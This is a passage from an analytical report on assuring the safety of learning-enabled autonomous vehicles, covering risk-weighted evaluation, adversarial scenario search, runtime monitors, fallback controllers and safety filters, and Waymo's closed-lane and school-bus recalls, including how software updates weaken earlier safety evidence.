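where qₛ is the frequency of scenario s, pₛ is the model's probability of failing in it, hₛ is the severity of the harm, and r is the tolerated risk.

This invented example compares two models in two scenarios. A failure when passing a parked car has a severity of 1, and a failure when a pedestrian steps out has a severity of 100. Model A fails once in 100,000 encounters with parked cars and 10 times in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. Model B fails three times in 100,000 with parked cars and twice in 100,000 with pedestrians. Pedestrians may make up 1 to 5 per cent of encounters, and the tolerated risk is 20 per 100,000 encounters.

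| Per 100,000 encounters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, with 1 per cent pedestrians | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Risk, with 1 per cent pedestrians | 11 | 5 |
| Risk, with 5 per cent pedestrians | 51 | 13 |

Model A looks almost three times as good as model B by average error. But model A's risk exceeds the limit where pedestrians are common, while model B's stays within it across the whole range of pedestrian shares. Risk changes linearly with that share, so checking both ends of the range is enough.

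Under this proposal, a model that must handle every possible mix may become extremely cautious and perform poorly, so the committee suggests researching models that adapt to current conditions or switch between several specialised ones. The method would also need datasets labelled with scenarios and severities, but few public datasets for safety-critical systems exist. It cannot reduce the risk from unlisted scenarios.

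### Looking for the cases that cause failures

Developers can also search for dangerous cases instead of waiting to record them. In *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, Matni, Pappas and Recht plan to build "safety-rich data" by finding situations that break the system and adding them to the training set.

Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Wang and colleagues tested a driving system with their AdvSim software. AdvSim altered the paths of one or more nearby vehicles in recorded traffic, simulated what the car's lidar would detect, ran the complete driving system, and kept the variation with the worst result. Collisions rose by 376 per cent. The team then retrained the system on the original data plus the adversarial cases, which reduced collisions to 17.7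 per cent of cases.

The directed data helped, but the car still crashed in more than one case in six. These scenes were chosen to cause trouble, and the crash rate is far higher than in normal driving. Dietterich leaves open how much improvement further rounds would bring. Searching the retrained system for new failures would be a stricter test, because the retraining may have fixed only the weaknesses that the first search found.

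Directed collection distorts how often situations appear in the data, but a developer who knows how the search chose its samples can correct for this. In Dietterich's example of a runway detector for aircraft, a directed search placed 57.2 per cent of its samples in regions where the detector failed, compared with 0.6 per cent for random sampling. The developer can weight each failure by P(s)/Q(s), where P(s) is the probability of situation s in normal operation and Q(s) is its probability in the search. The search's final estimate of the failure probability was 0.58 per cent, close to the result from random sampling. The accuracy of the correction depends on how well P, the developer's model, describes normal operation.

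### Whether more data will close the gap

Accuracy often improves with the amount of data along a predictable curve, which gives some support to the optimistic view that a large enough fleet will eventually record everything that matters. The National Academies committee suggests that designers use such curves to estimate how much data they need. The amount can be enormous. If, hypothetically, errors fell with the square root of the amount of data, reducing them a thousandfold would require a million times as much data.

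The main objection concerns rare cases. Liu and Feng (2022) describe a "long-tail challenge" in which dangerous but improbable scenarios seem endless, even after millions of test miles. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, calculated how many samples a developer needs to be 95 per cent confident of having seen every type of scenario above a given frequency. For most of the traffic mixes they tried, the number was close to what the 3/n rule gives, ranging from about 3,000 samples for types that make up one scenario in 1,000 to about 333,000 for those that make up one in 100,000.

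Ruling out any single unseen type of event above some frequency doesn't limit how often the unseen types occur in total. A thousand unseen types, each occurring in one of every million scenarios, would together occur about once in every thousand. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if dangerous events are spread across this many rare types, finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford.

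Repairing weaknesses one at a time may also achieve little. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of normal operation. If a car had 10,000 weaknesses that each caused one failure in 100 million encounters, it would fail once in 10,000 encounters, and fixing 100 weaknesses would remove only 1 per cent of the failures. More data helps much more when one repair fixes many weaknesses, for instance if better training on partly hidden people also helps the car detect wheelchair users behind parked cars.

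The disagreement is partly about how long the tail is, which a developer can measure by recalculating the Good-Turing estimate as the data grows, using the same definition of a kind each time. Suppose the fleet with 800 single sightings in its first million encounters records a second million. If 800 kinds have been seen only once across both million, the chance of meeting something new has halved from one in 1,250 to one in 2,500. If the number is 1,500, the chance has fallen only to one in 1,333, and another million encounters on the same streets are unlikely to help much.

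## Safety in deployment: unfamiliar conditions and fallbacks

However much data a developer collects, its cars will encounter situations the data did not contain. A car can get through such a situation without harm if it detects that something is wrong and has a safer action available.

### What a runtime monitor can notice

During a drive, a runtime monitor can easily check some of the assumptions behind the car's safety argument. A rain sensor can detect that the road is no longer dry, and a satellite position shows whether the car has left the mapped city. Checking whether a camera image resembles the training data is much harder, because nobody can write a rule that captures what millions of pictures look like.

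*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) uses two methods, each of which gives an input a single uncertainty score. The first, a deep ensemble, is a group of networks, for example five, that have the same design but start training from different random values. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, so the score is how much their answers vary. Running five networks at once takes a lot of computing power. The second method, SCOD, takes less and adds a score to one network that developers have already trained. It stores a compressed summary of the curvature of the training error as the network's parameters change, then checks whether a new input produces a similar pattern.

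Both scores measure how unfamiliar an input is, not how wrong the network is. A network may locate an unfamiliar object correctly or misjudge a familiar one. If the monitor was trained on the same images as the driving model, both may fail on the same inputs.

### Handing control to a simpler system

The Simplex architecture gives a car two controllers. A high-performance one drives most of the time, and a simpler one, which engineers can verify, takes over when safety is at risk. The safety argument then depends on the simpler controller and the mechanism that switches between the two, so the high-performance controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

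*DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025), from the Illinois-led project that NSF funded, applies this design to collision avoidance in ground and air vehicles. Each side has its own perception, planning and control. The learned side uses data from every sensor, but the assured side uses only data from reliable sensors and plans for the worst case. While the assured side controls the vehicle, the learned side continues to collect data and learn, which gives it time to recover.

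The switch has to happen while the fallback can still reach a safe state. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the learned controller may keep control until the next check only if

d − e ≥ v(T + τ) + v²/(2b)

Here d is the measured distance to the obstacle, e the largest possible error in that measurement, v the car's speed, T the time between checks, τ the delay before the brakes act, and b the fallback's braking rate. The formula assumes that the learned controller does not speed up between checks.

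For example, a car might travel at 15 metres per second, check its distance to an obstacle every 0.1 seconds, and measure that distance with an error of up to 1 metre. Its brakes engage after 0.5 seconds and slow it at 6 m/s². The fallback must then take over as soon as the measured distance drops below 28.75 metres. On a wet road, where the car brakes at only 3 m/s², that threshold rises to 47.5 metres. If the fallback's sensors reach only 40 metres, the car has to slow to about 13.6 metres per second to drive safely in the wet.

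DeSimplex handles more complicated movements by calculating a "safety tube" in advance and switching when the vehicle and obstacle approach its edge. Hovakimyan and colleagues design the safe region around what the fallback can do. A better fallback therefore gives the learned controller more freedom, and a poor one forces the car to drive slowly.

Their presentation describes a design and reports no trials. The assured perception may be the hardest part to build. A fallback cannot avoid a pedestrian it has not detected, and engineers originally turned to learned components to detect pedestrians. Switching to a fallback also cannot help if someone steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that needs 26 metres to stop. The car has to slow down beforehand wherever a parked van might hide someone.

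### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that triggers the fallback too easily causes its own problems. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor raises an alarm in 99 per cent of unfamiliar encounters and 1 per cent of familiar ones. The table shows the results for a million encounters.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
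| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are real. Familiar encounters are so much more common that 1 per cent of them far outnumber all the unfamiliar ones. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to occur in about 1 in 10,000 familiar encounters instead of 1 in 100.

At 100 encounters an hour, each car would raise about one false alarm an hour. A fleet of 3,000 cars would raise about 3,000 an hour, and if each took a remote worker two minutes to clear, the company would need about 100 people working on them constantly. Those workers might well start to dismiss alarms without looking properly. Developers may also weaken the car's response, as Uber did with its one-second pause before hard braking.

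Whether a car should stop at every alarm depends on how much harm a needless stop does. With 101 false alarms for each real one, stopping every time reduces total harm only if the average justified stop prevents more than 101 times the harm that the average needless stop causes. If one justified stop in ten prevents a crash, then fewer than about one needless stop in 1,000 can cause an equally serious crash before the policy does more harm than good. That rate seems achievable on a quiet street but is much less certain on a freeway.

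The developer could require two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, their rate would fall to 1 in 10,000, the monitor would still catch 98 per cent of unfamiliar encounters, and about half the alarms would be real. But an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next, and waiting for a second alarm uses up distance the fallback needs for braking.

### Widening the safety margin

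A milder response does less harm when the alarm is false. Yun and Azizan's system, ATOM-CBF, makes a vehicle keep further away from obstacles as the uncertainty score rises. It builds on a control barrier function, a formula whose value is zero or more when the vehicle is in a safe state and negative when it is not. They use

h = |α| − arcsin(r/d)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, r the radius of a circle that encloses it, and α the angle between the vehicle's heading and the obstacle. The arcsine is half the obstacle's apparent width, so h is positive when the vehicle is not pointing at the obstacle. A safety filter checks each command from the main controller. If a command would make h fall too quickly towards zero, the filter replaces it with the closest command that would not.

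The filter gets d and α from a network, whose estimates may be wrong. An earlier method allowed for a known maximum error that did not grow with unfamiliar input. ATOM-CBF calculates its allowance as follows:

1. Run the network on familiar examples with known answers, and divide each error by the uncertainty score for that example.
2. Discard examples with unusually high or low scores, and take the largest remaining ratio.
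3. During operation, multiply this ratio by the current score to get the error margin.

If the largest ratio for distance were 0.5 metres per unit of score (an invented figure), a score of 0.2 would give a margin of 10 centimetres, and a score of 4 would give a margin of 2 metres.

Yun and Azizan first tested this on a simulated racing car with lidar. They trained its network on circular obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 metres, and then put squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres in the car's way. With a standard filter, the car had reached the goal every time when the obstacles were circles. The table gives the results for the new shapes, with 1,000 runs for each filter.

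| | Standard filter | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Hit the obstacle | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |

The deep ensemble was better than SCOD at detecting unfamiliar input. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar input at random, it scored the unfamiliar one higher 99.7 per cent of the time, against 95.6 per cent for SCOD. But its scores rose so steeply on the new shapes that the margins became very large, and the car got stuck in two-thirds of its runs.

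In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera was trained on high-contrast scenes containing a sphere and then tested with a cube in fog. It hit the cube in 97 of 100 runs with the standard filter and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF. The main controller was set to steer at the obstacle and had no goal to reach, so this test does not show whether the robot could still have done anything useful.

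By the 3/n rule, no collisions in 1,000 runs rules out a collision rate above about 0.3 per cent for those shapes in that simulator. The theory behind the filter does not explain this result, because it assumes that errors stay within the margin. With SCOD, the true distance lay within the margin only 21 per cent of the time, and the true angle 54 per cent. The second step of the calibration is also a concern, because some of the examples it discards combine a very low uncertainty score with a sizeable error, and these are the errors a monitor is most likely to miss. When Yun and Azizan kept such examples, the car reached its goal in only 28 per cent of runs.

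### Where stopping is dangerous

Getting stuck is harmless in a simulator, but a car that stops in a freeway lane might hurt someone. A driver approaching from behind at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², needs 120 metres to stop. If the stopped car is just beyond a bend or the top of a hill, the driver may not be able to see it from that far away. Stopping on a railway crossing is worse, and a pilotless aeroplane cannot stop in flight.

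On a freeway, it is usually safer to pull onto the shoulder or take the next exit. But to do this, the car must change lanes in fast traffic using perception that the monitor may have just flagged as unreliable. If the nearest safe place is 2 kilometres away, the fallback has to drive for over a minute at 30 metres per second. The switching condition should therefore count a state as recoverable only if the fallback can get the car to a safe stopping place.

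Slowing down without stopping can also be the wrong response, even when the system has recognized the hazard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, publishes manufacturers' recall reports. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable on a faster road, and then slow down without stopping. As an interim remedy, according to the same report, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. This narrowed the operating conditions while Waymo worked on the response.

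### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

A second group of Waymo incidents in 2026 is harder to diagnose. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended on 2 July. For the later events, it draws on Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

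| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the driving system on 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
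| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo releases an update to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

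California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department noted that the Route 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. To return to California freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

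One of the November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), it covers 4,488 vehicles and includes both the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, whereas the June recall included only the fifth. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, in addition to the three on 9 November, and reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall.

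The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

### Recognition, definition or fallback

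Waymo told NHTSA that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, and a closure that a car does not detect cannot trigger a fallback.

The cause of the Bay Area incidents is less clear. Waymo said its cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If a car detected the cones but drove between them to avoid something else, its perception may have worked correctly. The fault would then lie in how the software ranked hazards, and training it on more pictures of cones would not fix that. A passenger in one of the cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a merge. This might mean the software had detected a problem before the car entered the closed lanes, but cars hesitate at merges for many reasons.

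Waymo also had a problem with its operating conditions. Roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving, so a company that approves its cars for freeways must either teach them to handle closures or reliably keep them away. The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have routed its cars around them. Its June remedy included operational changes to identify such closures better. Unplanned closures are harder to avoid because a row of cones can change the permitted area within minutes. The November restriction is much easier to enforce because the locations of freeways are fixed.

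The fallback was also weak, because cars that had driven past the cones could continue at speed. The June remedy made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and allowed more help from remote staff. These changes apply after the car has first failed to recognize the zone, and they suggest that the earlier software had no adequate response for a car already inside. The best response is not obvious, because a car that stops among workers and moving machinery may put them at risk.

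The evidence therefore points to all three kinds of fault, and recognition faults are the best documented. It also indicates that the June remedy was insufficient, though the later incidents may have had a different cause. Waymo left the cause field blank in both its original June filing and its July amendment. In neither filing did it report how many of the Bay Area incidents involved missed cones and how many involved wrong priorities, or whether a monitor raised an alarm or remote staff intervened.

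Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these figures either, because neither the June filing nor the news coverage gives the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Eleven failures in 1,000 closures would be a rate of about 1 per cent, while eleven in a million would be about one in 91,000. To tell the possible causes apart, an investigator would need a log of each incident showing the objects the car detected, any alarms, the other hazards it was avoiding, and its speed after it passed the cones.

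## Safety through adaptation: what an update does to earlier evidence

Waymo responded to its freeway failures by updating its software, as robotaxi developers usually do. An update can remove a fault, but it also replaces the system on which the earlier safety record was based. The developer then has to decide how much of that record applies to the new system.

### How evidence goes out of date

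A robotaxi company usually retrains its software in a data centre and releases the result as an update. Each version has a number and a release date, so engineers can test it before it carries passengers, and an assessor can tell which version drove which miles.

A system that learns during operation has no such dividing line. If delivery robots adjust their own parameters after every trip, 100 robots on different streets gradually become 100 different systems, and no tester can keep up. Matni and colleagues aim instead for a mathematical guarantee on the design and adaptation process. Such a guarantee would have to limit every change the learning could make, for example with a speed cap that the learning cannot alter.

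Evidence can also go out of date while the software stays the same. School buses mostly disappear from American streets in June and return in August, so a clean record from July is very little evidence of how a car behaves around them. The version number does not reflect these changes, so a developer also needs to count how often the fleet meets each kind of situation.

### The argument for inheriting evidence

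Developers rarely start again from nothing after an update. They reason roughly as follows:

- Evidence shows that version 1 is safe.
- Version 2 differs from version 1 only in known ways.
- Those differences do not affect safety.
- Therefore version 2 is safe.

Engineers routinely rely on this argument. A car maker that buys the same brake pad from a second supplier does not repeat every crash test. With hand-written software, engineers can compare two versions line by line and trace which other parts use each changed line.

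When developers retrain a car's model, they know exactly what they changed in the data, but it is hard to know how the car's behaviour changed. Adding 1,000 pictures of wheelchair users to the training set, for example, may alter nearly every parameter in the model.

Showing that the differences do not affect safety is even harder, because a change to one part of the system can cause problems in a part that nobody changed. Version 2 also cannot inherit a better record than version 1 had. If version 1 encountered few school buses, its record provides little evidence about how version 2 will handle them.

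### Regression tests, staged releases and partial credit

Developers can support the weak premises in several ways. One is regression testing, in which they repeat the old tests on the new version. They need to compare the results case by case, since an average can hide new failures. Suppose version 1 fails 1,000 of 100,000 cases and version 2 fails 800. Version 2 might have fixed 500 old failures and introduced 300 new ones. If the new failures all involve children, the update may have made the car more dangerous even though its score improved.

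A staged release puts the new version on a few cars first, which limits both the damage it can do and the evidence it produces. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week, and an update makes cars pass one in 500 of them illegally. If 5 per cent of the fleet gets the update, those cars meet about 100 stopped buses a week. The chance of no violations in three weeks is 0.998³⁰⁰, or 55 per cent. The developer would probably notice no problem and release the update to every car.

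Statisticians can also give old evidence partial credit. The simplest method counts each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If version 1 completed 3 million clean trips and version 2 has completed 200,000, the 3/n rule gives these upper bounds on version 2's failure rate:

| Weight given to old trips | Equivalent clean trips | Upper bound per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3,200,000 | 0.9 |
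| One tenth | 500,000 | 6 |
| None | 200,000 | 15 |

Choosing the weight requires a judgement about the premises in doubt, and that choice makes a sixteenfold difference here. A fixed discount also misrepresents the danger, since an update may well be harmless in almost every situation and seriously harmful in one.

An assessor can model that danger directly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the update made the car pass one stopped school bus in 500, and a 90 per cent chance that it did no harm. Version 1's record cannot reduce the 10 per cent, however long it is. If version 2 encounters 500 stopped school buses without passing any, the probability that the update did harm falls to about 4 per cent by Bayes' rule, and after 1,000 to about 1.5 per cent. A million clean miles without a stopped school bus would leave it at 10 per cent.

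### Waymo's August update

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It paused, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, past the stop arm and near children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records the incident and the investigation the agency opened on 17 October after a media report. Since Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

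Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software update released on 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. The update changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

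The inheritance argument tends not to account for this failure. An accurate list of the August changes would have included prediction but not school buses. The feature that sent cars past the buses predated those changes, and by Waymo's account it had never caused this behaviour before.

Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who co-wrote the critique of industry standards, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo should have found the fault earlier if it was old. If it was new, he argues, different software drove the earlier safe miles, so those miles did not predict how the new software would treat school buses. Waymo's recall report indicates that at least the fault it describes was new.

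Waymo's monitoring partly worked. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and wrote a correction. The company decided on 30 October to release it ahead of the normal schedule. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the correction of the last car.

### Violations after the fix

Every school bus in Austin, Texas, carries cameras that record illegal passing. The city's school district released videos of 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The table shows what happened after Waymo began installing its correction.

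| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo starts the update and assures the district that software changes are in place |
| 5 to 14 November | Cars commit five of the 19 violations |
| 17 November | The update has reached every affected car |
| 1 December | A car passes a bus that has had its red lights flashing for nearly a minute |
| Early December | Waymo and the district collect data together |
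| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Three more violations |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a wrong answer from a remote worker |
| 14 January | A car passes a bus on a special-needs route |

The five violations after 5 November are weak evidence that the update was not working, because the cars involved may not have received it yet. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), treats them as proof. The five violations do show that Waymo's assurance came too early. The violation of 1 December, which the district's police chief described in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, is much stronger evidence that the update was not working, because every affected car had it by then.

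The district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Austin's figures aren't enough to tell whether it was right. Before the fix, the district counted about 1.5 violations a week. In the eight weeks or so from 17 November to 14 January, there were six. At the old rate, the probability of six or fewer in eight full weeks would be about 5 per cent. But if the schools were closed for three of those weeks, the probability rises to about 38 per cent, and the drop could easily be luck. Waymo was also expanding its service in Austin, so its cars may have been meeting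 more buses, in which case the rate per encounter fell further than the weekly count did.

The update may also have fixed one fault and left others. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault in its recall, all of them between 25 September and 14 November. A local television station reviewed the videos and found different patterns of failure, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Some cars stopped briefly and then went round the bus, which matches the recall. Others drove past the first stop arm before stopping, which seems more like a failure to recognise the bus or its signals in time. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, so some of those may predate the August release.

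The joint exercise in December also suggests that the problem was recognition. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses of different makes for the four-hour exercise, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said the purpose was to collect data on light patterns and conditions. Such data could help a car recognise flashing lights, but it would do little to correct a car that recognised them and drove on anyway.

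### The remote worker's answer

On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car met an oncoming school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what followed. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car's software sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went past, and the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a sixth vehicle followed it.

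Nobody was hurt. NTSB's report was preliminary and named no probable cause, although the trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its story *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The worker's answer was wrong, but it is unknown whether the worker was careless, had a poor view or misread the question. The question combined two points, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

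Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 44 cars in the recall, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company says the workers advise the cars and do not steer them. That distinction made little difference on East Oltorf Street, because the car had stopped correctly and moved off after the advice.

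A perfect update to the driving software could still have left this failure in place. If engineers had replayed the scene with a simulated worker who always answered correctly, the car would have passed the test. The claim has to cover the workers, their training, the video they see and the wording of the questions, and a change to any of these is also an update. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo on 3 December how it decides whether the car or a remote worker can judge that the car may proceed, and how it changes the workers' interface.

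A worker who wrongly tells the car to wait at a school bus holds up some traffic for a minute, but one who wrongly tells it to go may send it past the bus while a child is crossing. Waymo could therefore require more than one "No" before a car passes a possible school bus, for instance by also requiring that its own detector find no flashing red lights. A second worker would add less protection than it seems if both workers watched the same unclear video.

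### The November 2026 query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the filing, reports that the agency found "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) confirms this. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

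The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them came after it. By Waymo's account, the fault had been on the road for about two months when the update was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. Suppose cars committed 20 violations in 10,000 encounters before the update and 30 in 60,000 afterwards. Most of the violations would have come after the update, yet the rate would have fallen from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. The filing does show that the violations continued, although Waymo had described the remedy as complete.

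Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this statement. The lack of citations is stronger evidence in Austin, where all 519 buses have cameras, than it would be in a city where only bystanders report violations. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, 20 weeks of school would have produced about 30, so a count of zero would be very unlikely to occur by chance if Waymo's cars were still meeting as many buses.

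Even so, a clean record since March would be evidence for the software and procedures in use during that time. The Verge reported that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February that the company was examining each incident and had already added further fixes. The November 2025 remedy could have been inadequate even if a later one worked.

### What would have shown that the fix worked

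Waymo told Axios that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Koopman roughly estimated that their record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Austin's police said that about 98 per cent of cited drivers were not cited again that semester, though this comparison is harsh on a fleet that meets far more buses than any one person does. An assessor would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met to settle the matter, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle.

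Suppose the faulty software passed one stopped bus in 500 illegally (an invented rate). A clean run of n encounters puts the new rate below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so to show any improvement at all Waymo would need

3/n < 1/500, or n > 1,500

Showing a tenfold improvement, to one in 5,000, would require 15,000 encounters without a violation. If there were a single violation, it would take about 2,400 encounters to show a rate of one in 500 and about 24,000 to show one in 5,000.

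The stricter test is also hard to pass. A fix that cut the violation rate to a tenth would have a 74 per cent chance of getting through 1,500 encounters without a violation, but only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 15,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing the stricter test, the new software would have to fail no more than about once in 300,000 encounters. The old rate is uncertain as well. If the estimate of one in 500 came from 10 violations in 5,000 encounters, the true rate might be as low as one in 900, and even the easier test would need about 2,800 encounters without a violation.

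The four hours in Austin could not have provided this evidence. Two cars would each have had to meet a bus every 19 seconds to reach 1,500 encounters, and repeated passes by the same seven buses are far from independent.

Waymo's ordinary driving could have tested the fix. Peña told the Senate hearing that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week, according to techyes. At 2,000 a week, the fleet would reach 1,500 encounters in less than a week and 15,000 in under two months. If the fix had done nothing, the 1,500-encounter test would have led to about three more violations. Waymo could have made those less dangerous by putting staff behind the wheel during school hours, one of the options Koopman mentions.

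The count of school bus encounters would have to come from somewhere other than the software under test, because a car that fails to recognise a bus may not log the encounter. Its worst failures would then be missing from both the violations and the total. Bus-mounted cameras or the buses' own location records would give an independent count. The results should also separate cars that stopped and then drove on from cars that never stopped, because fixing one fault is little evidence that the other is fixed.

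### Approving changes in advance

US vehicle makers certify their own products, and NHTSA mostly acts once a defect has appeared. Waymo filed its school bus recall more than three weeks after it had installed the fix in every car. It also corrected an earlier fault involving gates and chains in November 2024 and issued the recall for it in May 2025, as Wessling (2025) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*.

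The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and it can approve some later changes in the same review. Congress gave it this power in 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the agreed tests.

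For example, a plan for software that finds lung nodules on X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain it for new makes of scanner. The manufacturer could release a new version under the plan only if it found at least 95 per cent of the nodules in a sealed set of test images and did no worse than the previous version on any scanner already covered. Using the software on children would be outside the plan and need a separate review.

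Such a plan strengthens the inheritance argument by limiting the manufacturer to changes described in advance and by setting the test for harmful effects before anyone has a result to defend. A developer could write a similar plan for a robotaxi, with a set of tests involving school buses that every new version must pass, whichever part of the software has changed.

Driving software would still be harder to test than X-ray software, because a car that edges forward changes what the bus driver and the children do next. A plan also tests only for effects its writers thought of. A plan would have caught Waymo's August fault if its tests had included a long enough wait beside a stopped bus, which is easy to specify now that the fault is known.

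### Design that never finishes

Dietterich argues that "design is never finished". When engineers make a machine robust against known hazards while saving cost and weight, they can leave it fragile against hazards they have not imagined. A resilient system is "poised to adapt", a phrase Dietterich takes from the safety researcher David Woods. The developer would treat the finished design as one of many possible designs and keep the tools and the alternatives available. When cars start to pass school buses, engineers could then reconsider the decision to give way to priority vehicles, instead of fixing only the latest problem it caused.

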